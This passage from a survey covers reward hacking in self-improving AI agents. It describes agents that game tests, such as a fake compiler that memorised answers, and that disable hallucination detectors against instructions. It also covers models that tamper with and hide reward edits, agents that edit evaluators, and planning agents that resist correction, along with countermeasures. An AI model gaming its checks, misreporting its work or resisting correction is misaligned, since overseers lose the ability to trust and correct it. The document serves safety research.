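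The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of experiences and used the choices to score each experience. They then searched for inputs that would score highest. For text, they used reinforcement learning to train a model to write appealing descriptions. One describes sunlight through leaves, fresh bread, children's laughter and a loved one's hand. They also made "soft prompts", which are strings of numbers fed straight into a model and need not correspond to any words.

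Images allowed a more precise search, because a computer can change the colour of each pixel by a tiny amount. Starting from random noise, the researchers repeatedly calculated which changes would raise the model's score and made them. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the research, reports that the image made for Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, a vision-language model, started with a score of about −2. It passed the best natural image after about 75 steps and levelled off near 4.5 well before the 500-step run ended. The finished images look like coloured static to people, but models describe kittens, pandas, smiling families and gardens.

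When models ranked 30 images alongside 644 written descriptions of events, they placed euphoric images above at least 97% of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that some models also preferred written descriptions of a cosy afternoon to curing cancer. In contrived settings, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. These choices were hypothetical, so they show how models rank descriptions and images but don't show that a model would act on those rankings if someone's life were at stake.

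The researchers also tested what models did when their choices had immediate results. Each model chose among four unlabelled options, which showed it different kinds of image: euphoric, good natural, poor natural or deliberately unpleasant. It had to try every option in the first four rounds and could then choose freely. Over 100 rounds, the three models tested picked the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

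The Center for AI Safety describes such behaviour as similar to addiction, but the comparison only partly fits. The models kept returning to one stimulus, like the rats with electrodes, but they gave up nothing they needed, unlike the hungry rat that ignored its food. Repeatedly picking the best of four options was also a sensible way to get more of what they preferred in this test.

The pull was much weaker when it conflicted with the models' training. When researchers offered euphoric images as a reward for complying with unsafe requests, compliance rose, but usually by no more than 10 percentage points and in most cases by less than 5. Images made for one model also had little or no effect on others, so researchers had to search for new images for each model.

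It is unclear what the models' preferences represent. The researchers had optimised the images only for pairwise choices, but the models' ratings of their own wellbeing also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their writing became more cheerful. This suggests that the images affected something more general than the answer to one question. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes checking whether several measures agree and whether the supposed state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. The measures agree fairly well for these images, and the choice experiment provides some evidence on the second question. But in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026), Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, says that a model might be playing a character, expressing what a helpful assistant would feel.

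Premise 3 requires pleasing content to take less effort per point than useful work, whether or not the model feels anything. The image experiments support part of this. A few hundred steps of calculation produced an image that a model ranked above the end of world hunger, and showing it again takes almost no effort. If an agent judged its own success by preferences like these, an image of static could score higher than any work it was likely to do.

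But researchers made the euphorics, using access to the models' internal calculations that a deployed model normally lacks, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether an agent would find such content by itself (premise 4). The researchers also never gave the models a choice between viewing a euphoric image and doing useful work for a comparable reward. A closer test would let an agent divide a fixed budget between its task and searching for inputs that it rates highly, and would measure how that division changed as the agent improved at both.

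## Evidence from agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that rewrites its own code has to find shortcuts by itself (premise 4), using only the files and tools it can access. Several such agents have run for days or weeks, and researchers have searched their logs for reward hacking.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best known of these systems. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine had to prove a rewrite was worthwhile before making it. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change first, then tests the result.

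Its agents write and repair software. Each consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and a scaffold of Python code that the agent can edit. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. From there, the system repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A language model reads the parent's log from a task it failed and proposes a general improvement to the scaffold.
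3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the child still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

A child can score below its parent and still join the archive, where it may later have better descendants. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the rule for picking parents. If an agent solves a fraction s of its tasks and already has c children, its chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to

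1 / [(1 + c) · (1 + exp(−10(s − 0.5)))].

The system is therefore about ten times as likely to pick an agent that solves half its tasks as one that solves a fifth, if neither has children. Once the better agent has nine children, that advantage is almost gone.

The agents cannot edit the archive or this rule. Zhang and colleagues kept both fixed because their computing budget was limited, and suggest letting agents modify them in future.

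The main run lasted 80 rounds and took about two weeks. It raised the best score on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real problems in published software, from 20% to 50%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit parts of a file, make several attempts at a task and choose the best, and keep a record of what had failed. The best SWE-bench score was only 39% when the first agent did all the editing, and 23% when the system had no archive and always edited the latest working agent.

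Most of this improvement seems to have been real. When Zhang and colleagues switched the best SWE-bench agent to a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent using the same model. The agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection, about twice the original agent's score. A trick specific to SWE-bench would probably not have raised the Polyglot score.

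### A perfect score for the wrong reason

The system cheated when its developers gave it a different objective. The experiment began with a fault in the language model, which sometimes wrote that it had used a tool when it had not. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, describes an agent that produced a false log of passing tests it had never run. The agent then read the log as part of its input, so it continued as though its code had passed.

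Sakana AI presents this as reward hacking, but the benchmark scored the final program with its own tests, so a false log could not have raised that score by itself. The false log mainly misled the agent that wrote it.

Zhang and colleagues then had the system try to stop its agents from inventing tool use. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this, and ran the system for 150 rounds. Agent 96 legitimately scored 1.67, after its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and then tried various ways to deal with invented calls. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it did so by disabling the detection of invented tool use, despite an explicit instruction to leave the relevant part of the code alone.

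This was reward tampering. The scoring function was unchanged, but the information it received no longer showed when the agent was inventing things. It also fits premise 3, because two edits were enough to get a perfect score, which the honest agents never reached.

The agents could not see the detection functions while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of hacking was more frequent when the agents could see these functions, but do not say how much more. The developers found the problem because the archive records every change and its ancestry. Lenat caught H59 in Eurisko in much the same way, by reading what the program had written.

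### Reward tampering in 2024

Language models had already tampered with their rewards under more artificial conditions. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a model trained on a series of tasks, each allowing worse cheating than the last. In the first, it could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished.

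Anthropic gave a model access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward. The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to change its reward in 100,000 trials.

Training had never rewarded the model for tampering, so it must have generalised from the milder cheating. The research agent, by contrast, keeps an edit to its rubric because the edit raised its marks. Training the model not to flatter users made tampering much rarer but did not eliminate it. Adding Anthropic's usual harmlessness training made no significant difference.

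The experiment showed that this could happen, but not how often it would in practice. Anthropic had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training and given it a private space for planning.

A rate of 45 in 32,768 is about 0.14%, but rare events matter more in a loop that keeps whatever scores best. If every proposed rewrite had a 0.14% chance of tampering, a run with 1,000 proposals would have about a 75% chance of including at least one that tampered. If the tampering worked, the high score would make the loop more likely to keep that rewrite.

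Later studies found higher rates. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites Thaman's finding that reinforcement learning raised the rate at which models exploited flaws in their tasks from 0.6% to 13.9%. It also cites Khalifa and colleagues, who found that cheating in just 1% of a model's training examples led to severe reward hacking when reinforcement learning followed.

### Improvement without a diagnosis

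The Darwin Gödel Machine shows its improvement process a task chosen at random from those the parent agent failed. One analysis of the system's public logs tested whether the resulting edits respond to that task. If they do, the edited agents should fix it more often than they fix the parent's other failures. The method follows a classic experiment by Luria and Delbrück, who asked whether mutations respond to the conditions that select them.

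Of 145 edits, 12 (8.3%) repaired the chosen failure, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The repair rate for the other failures was 11.6%. An advantage for the chosen failures of eight percentage points or more would probably have been detectable in these data, but a smaller one might not have been.

A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run fixed about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. To test whether selection could turn such edits into a large improvement, He simulated the run with edits that had no effect on average. The best agent reached 51% in the typical simulation, compared with 50% in the real run.

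The simulation's agreement with the logs is weaker evidence than it appears, because the simulation took the spread of good and bad edits from those same logs. An intelligent edit can also help with other failures as much as with the one that prompted it, for instance by removing a cause they all share. In a separate experiment, showing a small language model the relevant failure raised its repair rate by 20 percentage points compared with showing it a similar one. The logs are therefore consistent with blind selection but do not prove it.

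They also allow a rough estimate of how much of each gain was real. According to He, edits in the main run changed the score with a standard deviation of 7.2 points, of which chance variation in testing might account for 3.3. That leaves about 6.4 for real differences. By the selection formula, the real share of a child's lead is then

6.4² / (6.4² + 3.3²) ≈ 0.79.

About four-fifths of the lead would therefore remain in a second test on the same tasks. This estimate cannot detect lasting errors, such as an edit that helps on the benchmark but not on other software. He also found that most of a measured difference between parents passed to their children, so lasting errors could have accumulated along with real improvements. A self-improvement loop that raises its scores this way can pick up shortcuts that no agent was looking for.

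### How often a higher score is a real gain

The transfer tests suggest that the Darwin Gödel Machine mostly avoided this problem on coding tasks, but other optimisation loops have done worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from Weco AI, measured how often agents improved their visible score without improving the result that mattered. The agents repeatedly rewrote code for a task, tested it and built on the best versions. They did not edit their own scaffolds, so the study is evidence about selecting code by a proxy score, and only indirectly about self-modification.

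The study tested agents on two benchmarks. In 43 tasks from KernelBench, agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. They saw how fast a kernel ran in isolation, while the researchers also measured how fast a full AI model trained with the kernel installed. In ten tasks from ALE-Bench, agents had to improve methods for problems such as scheduling and packing. They saw their scores on a few test cases, and the researchers checked the results on a larger hidden set.

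The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. By this measure, 73.8% of results on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench were hacks. The study used three leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, whose hacking rates on KernelBench ranged from 70.5% to 84% without countermeasures.

These rates include many cases that most people would not call cheating. A kernel that runs 5% faster by itself may not noticeably speed up a program that spends little time on it. If a kernel had no effect on training speed, random variation in timing would make training appear no faster than before about half the time, and the kernel would be counted as a hack.

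The gap grew with the length of the search, from 26.4% after ten steps to 57.8% after 100 on KernelBench. The abstract describes these figures as hacking rates, but the results section describes them as the gap between success on the visible measure and success on the real one. The widening is partly built into the procedure, because the best visible score so far can never fall, while nothing in the loop stops the real result from getting worse. It also fits the drift model, in which real improvements run out before the evaluator's errors do.

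The researchers tried to reduce hacking by having the agent review its own history and ask whether it was exploiting the benchmark. Some agents did this at random, after a set share of steps, and others did it whenever they reached a new best score:

| When the agent reviews its work | Hacking on KernelBench | Hacking on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
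| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On KernelBench, reviewing 15% of steps helped but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. This is hard to explain, so chance may account for much of the pattern. Reviewing each new best score also seemed to help on KernelBench, but on ALE-Bench it was associated with the highest hacking rate. The reviews did not change the visible score, so the search still favoured whatever raised that score.

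SpecBench, which includes the workshop paper as an appendix, extends the method to 30 larger programming tasks, from a simple file reader to an operating system. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features without adding new requirements. The leading agents all passed nearly every visible test, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely.

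In one run, an agent wrote a real compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Because the search selected on the visible score, it later replaced this compiler with a fake that had memorised answers to the visible tests. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Such blatant cheating was rare. More often, features worked separately but failed together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, though the agent could just as well have tried and failed to build something difficult. The measure also can't flag a program that fails every test, because there is no gap between its visible and hidden scores.

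The worst gaps grew with task size. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps. Showing agents some tests that combined features cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

Close human supervision did not remove the gap either. Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous supervision, and it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled most valid programs correctly but accepted many invalid ones. The test suite used in its development had never checked whether it rejected invalid programs.

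### A line of agents that hacked less

Later in 2026, much the same team at Weco AI found that reward hacking fell as agents improved. Srikanth and colleagues tested agents from the eight-day run of AIDE², in which one agent rewrites the scaffold of another. They again used kernel tasks, which had played no part in choosing the agents. The first agent hacked in 55% of cases, the agent from step 47 in 39%, and the final agent, from step 85, in 32%. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years also hacked in 39% of cases.

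This does not contradict the workshop paper, because the two studies followed different kinds of change:

| | Workshop paper | AIDE² study |
|---|---|---|
| What changes along the series | The same agent searches for longer | A new agent has a rewritten scaffold |
| Steps on each kernel task | Up to 100 | 20 |
| What decides which version survives | The visible score | A hidden grade |
| What counts as a hack | Faster in isolation, no faster in training | More than 2% faster in isolation, but less than half the speed-up survives in training |
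| Models that write the kernels | Three leading models | Gemini 3 Flash |

In both studies, a kernel that crashes in training also counts as a hack. Hacking could increase during every search and still be lower for later agents than for earlier ones at the same step. Srikanth and colleagues did not report what would happen if their agents continued to 100 steps.

The rates are not comparable either, because the two studies define a hack differently. A kernel that ran three times as fast in isolation but made training only 1.2 times as fast would count as a hack only in the AIDE² study, while one that ran 1% faster in isolation and made no difference to training would count only in the workshop paper. The difference in definitions cannot explain the fall within the AIDE² study, since all its agents faced the same test.

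One explanation is that AIDE² chose between agents by the hidden grade, so a scaffold that encouraged overfitting to the visible score would tend to be rejected. Across three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that it rejected had beaten the current best agent on the visible score. A loop guided by that score might have kept them. Some may have done worse on the hidden grade by chance, but using the hidden grade clearly changed which agents AIDE² kept.

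A simpler explanation is that the final agent's scaffold includes a reminder, every time the language model writes code, that a hidden test will score the result and that the model should prefer robust solutions. That reminder might reduce hacking without any deeper improvement. Researchers could test this by adding the reminder to the first agent, but Srikanth and colleagues do not report doing so and say they don't know which rewrites caused the fall. They can exclude the final agent's rule meant to avoid lucky high scores, because when they replayed it on past runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

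Chance may also have contributed. The test covered 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, so the rates correspond to 21, 15 and 12 hacks. The final agent hacked in only three fewer cases than the human-designed one. The fall from 21 to 12 is about two standard errors if the cases are independent, but several may involve the same kernel. Srikanth and colleagues report hacking rates only for agents from the first of AIDE²'s three completed runs.

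One of the final agent's changes affected the evaluation. A scoring script for one task failed completely whenever a single test case failed, and the agent added a patch that let the other cases count. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair also removed a cause of low grades, so selection would tend to favour it whether or not it was fair. An agent that can make helpful changes to its scoring may also be able to make harmful ones.

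### An audit of inherited changes

Hacking rates measure results, so they can miss a change that makes an agent's records less trustworthy without raising its score. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) searched the published logs of five systems for such changes. It defines *harness tampering* as a misaligned change to the scaffold, such as one that makes an agent look better without making it more capable, or one that breaks a rule about access or record-keeping.

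They classify each case by where it occurs and what it violates. The first part of the classification covers five jobs that a self-improving system must do: running an agent, evaluating it, selecting which versions to keep, recording results, and passing information to later rounds. The second covers seven obligations:

| Obligation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion that the system draws from it |
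| Representational fidelity | Records match what happened |
| Procedural integrity | Changes follow the required procedure |
| Access boundaries | The agent stays within its permissions |
| Protected state | Protected files keep their required contents |
| Provenance | Results carry the right version, run and source |
| Completeness | Every required item is present |

If an edit makes the system record a perfect score regardless of the true result, for example, the edit is a failure of representational fidelity in recording. The classification depends on what the code does, so it applies even without evidence of intent or any benefit to the agent. It therefore covers careless bookkeeping as well as reward hacking.

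Wang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the auditor. To test it, they planted harmful edits in real code changes, along with harmless edits that appeared to serve the same purpose. It located 74.9% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. They then ran it on the real logs:

| System | What it changes | Rounds with a finding | Findings per round | Findings carried by the final best agent |
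|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Designs for new agents | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | Its agents and the process that rewrites them | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own scaffold | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | Research files, but not its own scaffold | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | Workflows for language models | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The kinds of finding also differed. In HyperAgents, 59% of findings concerned evaluation. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% concerned recording, an unusually large share. In ADAS, the largest group, 42%, concerned how agents ran. An auditor that checked only evaluation code would therefore miss much of what this one flagged.

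These rates probably overstate how often tampering occurs. A single round can contain many edits, and the auditor can wrongly flag any of them. If it wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits independently, a round with 15 of them would have about a 62% chance of at least one false alarm. Ordinary edits should cause fewer false alarms, because the harmless edits in the test were designed to resemble tampering. But the auditor also missed a quarter of the planted cases, and such misses lower the rates. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of the real findings by hand.

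Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Darwin Gödel Machine, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents and said the modifications had focused mainly on coding ability. Both accounts could be accurate, because an edit that leaves an incomplete log would count as a finding for the auditor but need not be malicious or affect a benchmark that runs its own tests.

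The findings matter more if later agents inherit them. Cheating on a single task produces one misleading result, but a change to the agent's scaffold may pass to every descendant. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten rounds were still present in the final best agents after 80 to 100 rounds.

An agent can also pass an inflated score on to its descendants. Suppose an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine solves 45% of its tasks, but a change to its scaffold raises its measured score to 50%. The rule for picking parents makes it about a third more likely to reproduce than an accurately scored agent with the same ability and the same number of children. Its children inherit both the extra five points and the advantage in selection. Comparing a child with its parent would not reveal the problem, because both scores contain the same error.

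The audit does not show that selection favoured the tampering. A harmless flaw can survive because no later edit removes it, or because it came with a useful change. At 1.18 findings per round, three typical changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine would add about 3.5 findings, as many as its final agent had. Researchers could test whether selection played a role by removing each flagged change from the agents that inherited it and measuring their scores again.

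## Design rules for agents that modify themselves

A degenerate loop needs all five premises of the thought experiment, so removing any one of them should prevent it. Lenat tried to remove premise 2, that the agent can raise its score without doing the work, by putting part of Eurisko where no heuristic could change it. Researchers have since proposed rules to remove the other premises too, and have begun to test these rules on working systems.

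### Judge changes by the current objective

Premise 5 is that nothing in how the system judges changes counts against the shortcut. Current-objective evaluation removes it by making the agent score every proposed change by the objective it holds now. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues apply this idea to reinforcement learning with the help of causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing can affect another. An ordinary agent whose reward function can change has two routes from an action to its next reward:

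action → state of the world → reward

action → reward function → reward

An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from the agent's actions to its reward. One path runs through the world, where the agent earns reward by doing useful work, and another runs through the reward function, which the agent can tamper with. Designers can remove the second path by scoring all future periods with the reward function in force when the agent chooses its action. That function exists before the action, so the action cannot affect it.

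A longer path remains, because today's action can change the function that guides tomorrow's:

action → next reward function → next action → later state → reward by today's function

To see what this path does, Everitt and colleagues return to their simulated world of rocks and diamonds. In this version the agent starts with a faulty function that rewards rocks, and a person standing on one square corrects it if the agent passes. The best policy depends on the kind of agent:

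| How the agent plans | What happens to the reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | The agent makes it reward both objects | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses today's function and foresees changes to it | The agent avoids the person to preserve it | Rocks |
| Uses today's function and ignores possible changes | The person corrects it | Diamonds |

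The agent that foresees changes is the realistic agent of the earlier theorems, and it defends its faulty goal. The agent that ignores changes resembles the ignorant agent, which has no reason to resist corrections or to protect its function from accidents. The choice therefore depends on whether designers worry more about accidents or about being unable to correct the agent.

These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world, not its own future contents. The agent that foresees changes to its reward function must also be unable to learn anything about the world from them. Otherwise it might alter the function just to see how its user reacts.

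Everitt and colleagues describe another design, in which the agent plans for corrections without resisting them. It treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and people's corrections as evidence about it. In the grid world, it would go straight to the person to find out what to collect. But an agent that seeks information might interrogate people forcefully to get it. The agent also has to assume how corrections relate to what people want, because it never observes the intended rewards and so cannot learn the relationship from data. If the assumption is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

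Current-objective evaluation would block only one of the research agent's four edits in the earlier invented run. The agent would refuse to change the rubric because doing so wouldn't raise its score under the present one. It would still adopt a more confident tone, omit the section on limitations, and hide weak reports from the judge, since each of these edits does raise that score. Hibbard's model-based utility functions are meant to deal with the false input created by hiding reports, but fixing the confident tone requires a better rubric.

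### Screening experience before learning from it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned current-objective evaluation into a working algorithm. Their agents learn from a memory of past experiences, each consisting of a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed. Learning from an experience changes the agent, so the algorithm treats each new one as a proposed self-modification:

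1. The agent acts and observes the result.
2. If the reward is close to what its current reward model predicts, it stores the experience and learns as usual.
3. If not, it makes two copies of itself and gives both the same amount of training, one with the new experience and one without.
4. It runs both copies and scores their behaviour by its present standards.
5. It stores the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

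The score for a run of n steps is

Σ γᵗ·R(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ·Q(sₙ, aₙ),

where the sum covers the n steps, R is the reward that the current model predicts for taking action a in situation s, and Q is the agent's current estimate of all the reward that will follow. Both stay frozen during the comparison.

The copies need a lot of training, 5,000 updates by default. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent before and after a single update, the check did not reliably prevent hacking. The agent's behaviour changes only once its value estimates have started to favour the hack, and by then the hack is acceptable by its current standards.

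Tests of the method covered four grid worlds and three simulated robots. In one grid world, the agent should push a box upwards, but it gets 5 points each time it presses a cell at the bottom, and pressing that cell repeatedly moves the box down. One of the robots, an arm that should reach for a target, gets 50 points if it holds its tip in a particular small region for 15 frames. Ordinary learners hacked their rewards, but in all seven environments, agents with the check ended up doing about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

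The check may deserve only part of the credit. Opryshko and colleagues also tried freezing the reward model after its initial training and letting the agent learn from everything, and this matched training on the true reward in five of the seven environments. The check was most clearly needed in a grid world with a forbidden shortcut and a supervisor who is sometimes absent, where performance collapsed without it. In another environment, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. The check worked there only because the researchers gave it a model of the world that the bucket could not distort, which amounts to solving the delusion box problem in advance.

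The method also needs some hacking-free experience from which the agent can learn its initial standards. Without any, the agent hacked like an ordinary learner. In the box world, 300 training steps on a version without the faulty cell were enough for every run to succeed. The checks made training the simulated robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

Suppose the agent's estimate of any policy's true return is off by at most ε. If it accepts an experience, the policy trained with that experience can be at most 2ε worse than the one trained without it, because the agent may have overrated the first by ε and underrated the second by ε. In practice, the two errors probably cancel to some extent, since the agent scores both policies by the same standards. The bound applies to a single decision, so small losses can still add up over many.

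It also gives little information when ε is large. Opryshko and colleagues point out that the method could fail on the boat race, where hitting targets earns points from the start. The agent would learn to value those points, and going round in circles would then pass the check.

### Keep the evaluator out of reach

The most direct way to prevent an agent from tampering with its evaluation is to store the tests, rubric and records where it cannot write to them. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how well this works for agents that build machine-learning models. Each agent could edit the files in its workspace, including the script that calculated its score. The researchers also kept an untouched copy of the evaluation code outside the workspace and logged every file that the agent's programs opened.

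They first ran scripted attacks that tried both to alter the evaluator and to read test data during training:

| What the researchers protected | Altering the evaluator | Reading the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always worked | Always worked |
| The evaluator | Never worked | Always worked |
| The test data | Always worked | Never worked |
| Both | Never worked | Never worked |

Unscripted agents tried to alter the evaluator in half of the episodes, though they were told only to improve the score. None tried to read the test data, and no attempt affected the score when the untouched copy of the evaluator did the scoring. The study used two agent designs equally often, so a rate of exactly one half may mean that one design always tried to edit the evaluator and the other never did. The language models were fairly weak, and it isn't clear that they understood what they were editing.

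Locking the evaluator made a typical episode 25% to 31% longer. The researchers did not consider agents that break out of the workspace by attacking the operating system. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they also try to remove the motive to tamper.

Test answers can leak even when nobody has tampered with the evaluator. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a case from production systems that rewrite their own instructions. The agents found answer keys stored in their environment and passed 100% of their tests, although their true capability was 68%.

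Another drawback of locking the evaluator is that it preserves any faults. For example, a strict lock would have stopped the final AIDE² agent from repairing a broken scoring script. A fixed evaluator also becomes less useful as the system improves and its variants become more alike, as in the earlier selection example.

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) had agents write scientific papers for an AI reviewer that never changed. The agents worked from titles and abstracts in a collection where human reviewers had accepted half the papers. By the end, the AI reviewer accepted all 75 of the generated papers used to measure progress. Its verdicts no longer distinguished one version of the writing agent from another, so they could not guide further selection.

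### Let the evaluator improve only against an outside anchor

The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets evaluators evolve along with the agents they judge. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it keeps an archive of edited agents. Each entry contains workers, such as a paper writer, and evaluators, such as a reviewer. An *anchor* keeps the evaluators tied to reality. It is a fixed set of cases with known answers that come from people or from running code. For paper reviewers, the anchor consists of real papers and the decisions that human reviewers made about them.

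The search proceeds in periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges all the workers.
2. The search also produces new evaluators and tests them on the anchor.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator takes over only if it beats the current one on the anchor. A tie keeps the current one.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, and scores old agents again only if the search returns to them.

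Step 3 compares evaluators using a cautious estimate of accuracy, so that a lucky start is not enough. An evaluator with S right answers and F wrong ones has a score equal to the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes how accurate it might plausibly be. For example, an evaluator that is right on 80 of 100 cases scores about 0.73, while a challenger that is right on 9 of 10 scores about 0.64.

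Erasing the old scores matters because an agent may owe its rank to the old evaluator's mistakes. In a run without this step, outdated scores accumulated, evaluators stopped being replaced, and the search kept returning to the same agents.

Premise 2 partly holds under this design, since the system does change its own evaluator. But leniency cannot get a reviewer promoted, because a more lenient reviewer would accept papers in the anchor that people had rejected. The system also cannot edit the code that runs the comparison.

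Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a similar one whose evaluators never change. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the new system's coding agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks and the other system's passed 75.0%. With only 28 held-out tasks, that is a difference of two tasks between single runs. On Polyglot, the agents passed 71.7% and 69.9% of 166 tasks, a difference of three.

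The gains were larger in paper writing. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the evolved writer's papers, compared with 21.8% from the writer trained under a fixed reviewer, although both used about the same amount of search. No human experts read the papers, so the higher acceptance rate could mean that the papers were better or only that they pleased AI reviewers more. One of the four reviewers also came from the same system as the evolved writer.

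There is better evidence that the evaluators came to favor AI-written papers less. The reviewer from the comparison system accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. To correct for this, the Red Queen Gödel Machine added a test that rewarded later reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted 29% to 31% of papers from the evolved writers and 32% of human ones. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, down from 84% for an earlier reviewer in the same run. The added test treats every AI-written paper that got through as a mistake, so if some of them deserved acceptance, it teaches reviewers to reject good papers.

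Replacing the reviewer did not stop writers from winning over their reviewers. In the experiment where the fixed reviewer accepted every paper, replaceable reviewers were still accepting about 90% of the papers in their own runs by the end. These figures are hard to compare because they come from different reviewers.

The anchor also limits what the evaluators can judge well. Iacob and colleagues note that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, while a good one keeps them accurate only on the kind of judgment it contains. Testing a reviewer on old acceptance decisions does not reward it for recognising a good paper that the original reviewers would have rejected. Errors in the anchor can also do harm. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a production system in which a test case listed a wrong answer as correct, and the optimiser deleted correct legal-compliance rules to match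 it.

### Pay only for verified results

Whether the shortcut takes less effort per point than the work (premise 3) depends on how the owners award points. They can change this by scoring the agent on tasks it has never seen, using checks it cannot predict, and charging it for the compute those checks use.

The earlier budget example shows the effect for an agent with 100 units of compute. As before, an attempt at a task costs 10 units and is worth 8 points if it succeeds, while a piece of pleasing content costs 1 unit and is worth 6. But now suppose that nothing earns points until it passes a held-out check, and that the agent pays 1 point for each check:

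| Strategy | Original score | Score with held-out checks | Score after paying for checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 40 | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| Upgrade, then do the work | 56 | 56 | 49 | 7 |
| Please the evaluator, never passing the check | 600 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Please the evaluator, passing one time in ten | 600 | 60 | −40 | 0 |
| Edit the old evaluator | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

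If the checks never fail, the upgrade is the best strategy even without a charge per submission, and the edit wastes 50 units. But if one in ten pieces of pleasing content gets through, pleasing the evaluator still beats the upgrade by 60 to 56. The charge reverses that, because pleasing the evaluator takes 100 submissions, while doing the work takes at most 10.

More generally, let f be the chance that a piece of pleasing content passes and c the charge for each check. Per unit of compute, the work earns 0.4 − c/10 and pleasing content earns 6f − c. They are equal when

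f = (0.4 + 0.9c)/6.

With no charge, content made to please the evaluator scores higher than doing the work if more than 6.7% of it passes. A charge of 1 point raises that threshold to 21.7%. A charge on the agent's own compute would not raise the threshold, because each strategy uses the same 100 units, but it could make an agent stop rather than produce content that almost never passes.

The penalty for failed attempts also makes the upgrade more attractive, because it is now worthwhile on budgets above 52.5 units instead of 60. But a penalty of 4 points or more would leave the agent with nothing to gain from ordinary work. Even a 1-point penalty would discourage it from trying a task with a one-in-ten chance of success, which would otherwise earn 0.8 points on average. A research agent under this rule might give up on the hardest and most valuable questions.

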